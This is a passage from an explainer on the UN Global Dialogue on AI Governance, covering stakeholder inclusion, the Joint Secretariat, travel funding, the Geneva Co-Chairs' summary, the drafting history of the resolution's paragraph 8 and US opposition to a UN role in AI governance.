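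The organisers did some of these things, though they may have planned them anyway. Each thematic discussion had a stakeholder co-lead, and some participants received travel support. The UN also published the submissions and a separate page of "insights" from them. But there is no sign that the Co-Chairs appointed a liaison or guaranteed half of the time, and they do not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

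After the meeting, the five coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative report praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship". They also wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples were among those underrepresented, and that governments and stakeholders had few opportunities to engage directly. They asked the Secretariat to tell speakers when they were on the list and to make any panel changes at least two weeks beforehand, which suggests that the organisation was rather hurried.

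For the New York meeting, the coalitions want help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and another way to contribute for those who cannot attend or get a chance to speak. They also urged the new Co-Chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy that falls between the two Dialogues. The UN has partly met another request by saying it will open a portal for submissions and hold regional consultations before each Dialogue.

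The hardest complaint to answer is about how much influence contributors have on outcomes. Participants at a workshop in Geneva concluded that international AI forums had fallen short on "transparency about how stakeholder input shapes outcomes", according to a Global Network Initiative report on the event. The UN's own definition of inclusion includes the chance for contributors "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". Publishing 1,532 submissions does not achieve this unless people can also find out what the organisers did with them. The Co-Chairs could explain this, and meet most of the other requests, without any change to the resolution.

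### The Joint Secretariat

In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". This means UN bodies have to reassign staff and money they already have.

The zero draft named three UN bodies. The final text mentions only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a network of more than 60 UN entities, and otherwise leaves the choice to the Secretary-General. The ITU and UNESCO lead that network, which may partly explain why they also coordinated the first Dialogue.

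The Joint Secretariat has four members:

- **The ITU** coordinated the preparations with UNESCO.
- **UNESCO** was the other coordinator. Its work on AI includes a 2021 recommendation on ethics that all its member states adopted.
- **The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET)** is the UN Secretariat's office for digital policy. Its head, Amandeep Gill, also chairs the steering committee of the fund that raises travel money.
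- **The Executive Office of the Secretary-General** is Guterres's own office.

The United Nations describes the ITU and UNESCO's coordinating role as an arrangement for the first Dialogue, so the division of work could change for the New York meeting.

The Co-Chairs' diplomatic missions also did much of the work. López called the missions of El Salvador and Estonia "quite small" and said that they had carried "enormous responsibility". Their governments therefore paid for part of the Dialogue through staff time, which does not appear in any UN account of contributions. Larger missions would find the workload easier to manage, which could matter when future Presidents of the Assembly look for Co-Chairs.

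### Money for the meeting

When a draft resolution would require extra spending, the UN Secretariat normally gives the General Assembly an estimate before the Assembly decides. The UN press summary of the 26 August 2025 meeting mentions no estimate for the AI resolution, though it mentions one for a trade conference in Geneva, for which Switzerland had agreed to cover the additional costs. The lack of an estimate for the Dialogue would fit paragraph 10 of the resolution, under which the Assembly expected no new spending.

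The Geneva meeting required a conference centre, overflow rooms, interpretation in six languages and months of staff time. Tammsaar thanked Switzerland for hosting it, but there appears to be no published account of how the organisers divided the costs.

### Travel support and its donors

In paragraph 11, the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which can pay for people from developing countries to travel. It wanted these contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency".

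The UN names four contributors for the Geneva meeting: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry, and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. They gave money or in-kind support to participants whom the Joint Secretariat selected after a global call. None of the four is an AI company, although paragraph 11 would allow AI companies to contribute.

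The UN's list omits the amounts given and the number of people who received help. The list arguably satisfies paragraph 11, which does not specify what donors must disclose, but outsiders cannot judge the scale of the support from it. If an AI company contributed, they would need to know the sum to assess whether the Dialogue had come to depend on that company's money.

One scheme, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's fellowship for civil society experts from the Global South, paid for international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. The scheme also aimed to improve the gender balance in AI governance, according to the foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship*.

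The Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund that began in 2023, helped to run the global call. The Fund is raising money for "a limited number of eligible candidates" to attend in person, according to its publication *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows that donors had given the Fund $8.58 million by the end of 2025, including $1.42 million that year. That money also pays for work on public digital infrastructure and open-source software, and there appears to be no separate figure for the Dialogue.

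Travel money affects who can influence the discussion, since the Dialogue meets only in Geneva and New York. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Bonyo, who runs her organisation from Nairobi, said even well-meaning discussions of AI governance were disproportionately concentrated in Geneva. The UN is accepting contributions for the 2027 meeting on a rolling basis.

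### The risk from UN budget cuts

The UN is also trying to cut spending through a reform programme called UN80. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reports that the plans include reviewing which jobs in New York and Geneva could be moved to cheaper cities. There appears to be no published estimate of how this will affect the Dialogue. ODET and the Secretary-General's office are probably the members of the Joint Secretariat most exposed to cuts, because they belong to the UN Secretariat, whereas the ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets. Under paragraph 10, the Dialogue has no dedicated funds to make up for any staff they lose.

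## What does the Dialogue produce, and what force do its outcomes have?

After every Dialogue, the Co-Chairs write a summary in their own name. In 2027, governments are also supposed to agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. Neither text can create legal obligations, but the common understandings would carry more political weight because governments cannot easily disavow text they have agreed to.

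Suppose many delegations in New York want AI companies to report serious incidents. The Co-Chairs could record this in their summary even if several governments objected. To make incident reporting a common understanding, they would need wording that the objectors would accept, and they might end up with something much vaguer or nothing at all.

### The Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September 2026, nine weeks after the meeting. It is 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

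Paragraph 7 requires the Co-Chairs to draft the summary but doesn't specify how. Revision 1 would have required them to consult member states and stakeholders while writing it, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Without that requirement, the Co-Chairs have more discretion, but a government that dislikes the summary can dismiss it as the opinion of two ambassadors.

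The Co-Chairs wrote that they had observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- **Opportunities and implications.** AI holds promise for development and innovation, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- **Divides.** Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, cooperation and access to technology are therefore essential.
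- **Human rights.** Human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- **Cooperation.** No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for working together.

These areas roughly follow the four thematic clusters, except that the safety cluster became a point about cooperation. None of them includes the words "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". None mentions frontier models either, although Guterres called for common baselines for such systems in his opening speech. Transparency, accountability and human oversight are also missing. The human rights point is cautious, with only a call to "consider" rights that many states already have a legal duty to respect. The Co-Chairs seem to have picked points that hardly any delegation would dispute.

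CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* notes that civil society groups asked for "precautionary red-line provisions" in the summary, citing a 2024 General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. However, none of the four areas includes a prohibition.

The summary also records that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments agree that they should cooperate on AI, but they have not yet agreed on much of what that cooperation would involve.

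The Center on International Cooperation treats the summary as a guide for the second Dialogue, showing the new Co-Chairs which areas of convergence they can build on and which gaps they still have to close. Its post says child protection stood out as a theme. CADE highlights the calls for developing countries to gain the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as use it, and for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

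Paragraph 8 requires the new Co-Chairs to take earlier summaries into account, including this one. A delegation that wants child safety among the common understandings can now cite the list of convergences from Geneva. That list offers no support for testing rules for frontier models, so a delegation that wants them will have to argue from the Panel's report or the speeches.

### What paragraph 8 requires

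Paragraph 8 of the UN General Assembly's resolution tasks the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue with holding "intergovernmental consultations". Only governments take part in the agreement. The Co-Chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but a company or civil society group cannot block a sentence or insist on one.

The subject is "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This wording allows governments to agree on a list of problems to work on together, such as child safety or access to computing power, without agreeing on how to solve them. It also allows them to write down principles for each area.

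The Assembly did not specify what form the result should take, so it could be a declaration, a two-page list or an annex to the Co-Chairs' summary. The Assembly also did not say how governments would show their agreement. UN negotiators usually seek consensus, meaning a text that nobody opposes strongly enough to ask for a vote, and the Co-Chairs will probably do the same.

The Assembly also did not say what should happen if the consultations fail. The Co-Chairs must hold them but cannot make governments agree. Without an agreement, the Co-Chairs could presumably still report the points on which governments had come close, though such a report would be much like another Co-Chairs' summary.

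The common understandings then go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact as "an input", and to unspecified "further discussions". Governments at the review may adopt them, change them or leave them aside. Even if the Assembly put them into a resolution, they would normally remain recommendations to states.

Because this task belongs to the second Dialogue alone, a third would produce only a summary unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

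### How the planned outcome changed in 2025

The co-facilitators proposed a different outcome in each of the first four revisions. The dates come from the United Nations calendar of the negotiations and from the resolution.

| Text | Date in 2025 | Planned outcome | Who would lead the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 1 | 15 May | Declaration for the General Assembly to adopt | Co-Chairs of each Dialogue held in New York |
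| Revision 2 | 4 June | Chapter on AI governance in the high-level review | Not specified |
| Revision 3 | 24 June | General Assembly resolution before the review | Two new co-facilitators |
| Revision 4 | 17 July | Negotiated declaration as an input to the review | Co-facilitators of the review |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | Common understandings in no specified form | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |

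Revision 1 was the most ambitious. Because it tied the declaration to meetings in New York, the Assembly might have adopted a new one every few years. It also included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly where governments would have met twice a year. According to CADE, the Plenary would have discussed the Panel's work, elected half of the committee that chose the Panel's members, and decided when and where to hold the next Dialogue. Governments could have used it to follow up on a declaration between meetings. The Plenary is absent from revision 2, and the final text has no equivalent.

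In revision 2, the co-facilitators replaced the declaration with "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the high-level review. In *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025), Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández told delegations they intended to finish soon. But the G77 said it could not support the draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a post by Global Partners Digital. The bloc wanted arrangements that prioritized helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and it insisted on the primacy of member states.

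Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft was firmer still. It provided for a resolution on AI governance that states would adopt before the review, after taking into account the summaries of the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls this "a contentious point during the negotiations".

In revision 4, the co-facilitators went back to a declaration, which CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identifies as the draft's main substantive change. The phrase "common understandings" first appeared in this revision, to describe what the declaration would reflect. The draft would have let stakeholders endorse the finished declaration but not take part in negotiating it.

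The co-facilitators then put revision 4 under a silence procedure, circulating the draft on Thursday 17 July and giving delegations until 1 p.m. on Friday to object (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). Under this procedure, which is a common way to close UN negotiations, the chairs send out a text and treat it as agreed if no delegation objects by the deadline. A single objection "breaks silence" and usually leads to more talks. The procedure is quicker than a meeting and lets reluctant governments accept a text without speaking in its favour.

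The text changed again, so at least one delegation probably objected. The page for the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, includes a file for a fifth revision with 1 August in its name. The UN's calendar and CADE's chronology stop at revision 4, so they do not show whether the new paragraph 8 was added in revision 5 or in the weeks after it.

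The final changes weakened the planned outcome. They replaced "negotiations" with "consultations" and removed the declaration, leaving no document to contain the common understandings. They also put the Dialogue's own Co-Chairs in charge of the talks instead of the review's co-facilitators, which may have helped, since the Co-Chairs will also run the New York meeting. Stakeholders lost the chance to endorse the result but gained a right to have their contributions considered beforehand. This is arguably better for them, because endorsing a finished text would give them no say in its wording.

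### Who objected to a stronger text?

No public account of the negotiations appears to name the delegations that opposed a resolution or a declaration, or to give their reasons. The available evidence suggests the resistance came mainly from outside the G77. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 said it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and for the new bodies to continue under "a strong intergovernmental framework". Given those aims, the G77 had little reason to remove a declaration, though its members do not always agree.

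Nothing public links the United States to the change in paragraph 8, although its later statements make it an obvious suspect. The United Nations summary of the adoption meeting reports no American statement on the AI text. The weaker wording may have helped persuade the United States not to request a vote, but this is a guess.

Some groups that wanted a strong Dialogue argued against a negotiated outcome. In June 2025, GPD urged governments to "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes" because it feared that states or corporate interests would dominate the process. The G77, by contrast, welcomed the involvement of companies, academics and civil society in a 2026 consultation but asked for the process to keep its "intergovernmental nature". Paragraph 8 is closer to the G77's position on this point.

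### What if the Assembly takes no decision in 2027?

Paragraph 12 provides that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference of the Dialogue and the Panel during the high-level review. Revision 2 of the General Assembly text had provided that the two bodies "shall be reviewed". The co-facilitators changed this to "may" in revision 3, and that softer wording remained. The Assembly can therefore hold the review without deciding anything about the Dialogue.

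The resolution does not specify what would happen if the Assembly stayed silent on continuation, but it seems more likely that the Dialogue would carry on. Paragraph 4 establishes it without an end date, paragraph 5 provides for a meeting every year, and paragraph 6 names the 2026 and 2027 host events as where it will "initially" meet. The Assembly also appointed the Panel's first members until February 2029, well after the review, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected the arrangement to expire in 2027. Someone who wanted to end the Dialogue could still argue that "continuation" implies a need for renewal, so that the terms of reference would lapse without a decision.

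On this reading, the Dialogue would still exist after silence in 2027, but it would have no named host event for 2028. The President of the Assembly could still appoint Co-Chairs under paragraph 7, and UN officials would have to find a suitable conference in Geneva. This would probably be manageable if most governments wanted the meeting to go ahead, but it would be harder if they had lost interest, because nobody would have a specific instruction to organise it.

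### The calendar to September 2027

The new Co-Chairs have about eleven months between their appointment and the review:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | Appointment of Williams and Cha as Co-Chairs |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, with the Panel's next annual report |
| Not announced | Consultations on common understandings |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact |

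On 12 November 2026, the Center on International Cooperation wrote that the Co-Chairs were still shaping a roadmap for the months ahead. They do not appear to have published one since. Its post argues that the need to deliver common understandings should influence the choice of themes and how the Co-Chairs run consultations, and that the result will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes.

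One choice for the roadmap is whether governments should reach agreement before or after the New York meeting. Revision 1 would have put the consultations before the meeting, but the final resolution leaves the timing open. If governments finished by May, ministers could present the result in New York and the Co-Chairs would have the summer in reserve. However, governments would have only the Geneva summary to work from, because the Panel would not yet have presented its new report.

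If the consultations continued after May, governments could use both the discussions and the report. Paragraph 8 uses the plural "summaries", which fits this option slightly better. Time would be short but sufficient. If the new Co-Chairs took nine weeks to write their summary, as López and Tammsaar did, they would publish it in early July, about two months before the Assembly's new session. They could also start consultations in the winter and leave the final wording until after New York, which may be the most practical course.

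The Panel can contribute before May. It has begun to publish thematic briefs, and under paragraph 1 its leaders may discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the Co-Chairs use this work as a "trusted scientific compass". That could help governments agree on which problems are serious, but would help less with questions of money or sovereignty, where the disagreement is not really about evidence.

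### How ambitious should the outcome be?

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, made the most detailed proposal for a stronger outcome. The two researchers at the Center on International Cooperation want a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework that governments would negotiate over the first two Dialogues. (It is separate from the planning roadmap that the new Co-Chairs are preparing.) It would have six annexes:

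- **Frontier models.** Governments would share a framework for testing the most capable systems, with common risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.
- **Information.** A declaration would set expectations for authentic content, elections and online platforms.
- **Capacity and access.** Countries would share computing power and multilingual data through regional hubs, perhaps with a voluntary fund.
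- **Public services.** Guidelines would set minimum standards for how governments buy, audit and oversee AI.
- **Interoperability.** Countries would agree on basic documentation and on templates for recognising each other's rules.
- **Institutions.** A paper would map existing bodies and compare three ways to coordinate them.

Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025 and argued that another declaration of principles would add little. They cited climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness as fields that advanced only when governments brought scattered efforts into one framework. A single package that combined risk management with access to technology might also appeal to countries with different priorities.

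Governments reached their climate and pandemic agreements through years of dedicated negotiations, with many rounds of talks on draft texts, which is not very encouraging for a two-day meeting. The same paper describes the Dialogue as "a non-negotiating format", so most of the work on the annexes would have to happen in the paragraph 8 consultations or in some new process. Those consultations cover only priority areas. Governments could use them to name frontier testing as a priority and ask for further work, but a system for recognising each other's rules would almost certainly need a separate mandate.

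By September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation was emphasising a more modest goal, turning broad participation into "common political understanding". In its post, the Center notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. Countries might reach a short agreement on child protection and capacity-building, but they are much less likely to agree on who may release a frontier model.

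One argument for limiting the Dialogue to connecting existing efforts is that other bodies already do much of the detailed work. The G7 has a code-of-conduct process for AI developers, the OECD works on AI policy, and governments have held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU calls international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation in an area where consensus has been "elusive". The head of the International Electrotechnical Commission adds that standards give companies credibility and access to markets, so firms have a commercial reason to follow them. On this view, the Dialogue would be most useful if it helped more countries find and shape these efforts without creating competing rules.

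Even Camelli and de Mooij accept that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. But smaller groups leave out most developing countries, and a standard for testing a model cannot settle political questions such as who should get computing power or which uses of AI governments should forbid. The common understandings could give the standards bodies some direction on those questions, which would be worth having even if the text were only a page long.

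### The United States and the UN's authority over AI

The United States rejects a leading role for the UN in AI governance. Early in 2025, it declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, but its officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American statement at the UN Security Council later that year as a "sharper break".

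In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Another 72 member states recorded no vote. The vote was about the Panel's membership and is weak evidence of support for the Dialogue. Ukraine, for instance, supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

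In a speech before that vote, the US representative called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, replied after the vote that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

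The Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, so the American objection is weak as a description of its present powers. It makes more sense as a concern about where the process could lead. Governments could cite common understandings in later resolutions, national laws or treaty talks, so a state that wants to keep the UN out of AI policy has a reason to oppose even a mild first text.

The objection also creates a problem for the new Co-Chairs. If they insist on consensus and the United States joins the consultations, it could block the text or demand major changes. If it stays away, as it did in Geneva, other governments may agree more easily, but the result would lack American support. The Assembly could also outvote the United States at the review, as it did over the Panel. This would give the common understandings formal status but would not make the United States any more likely to act on them.
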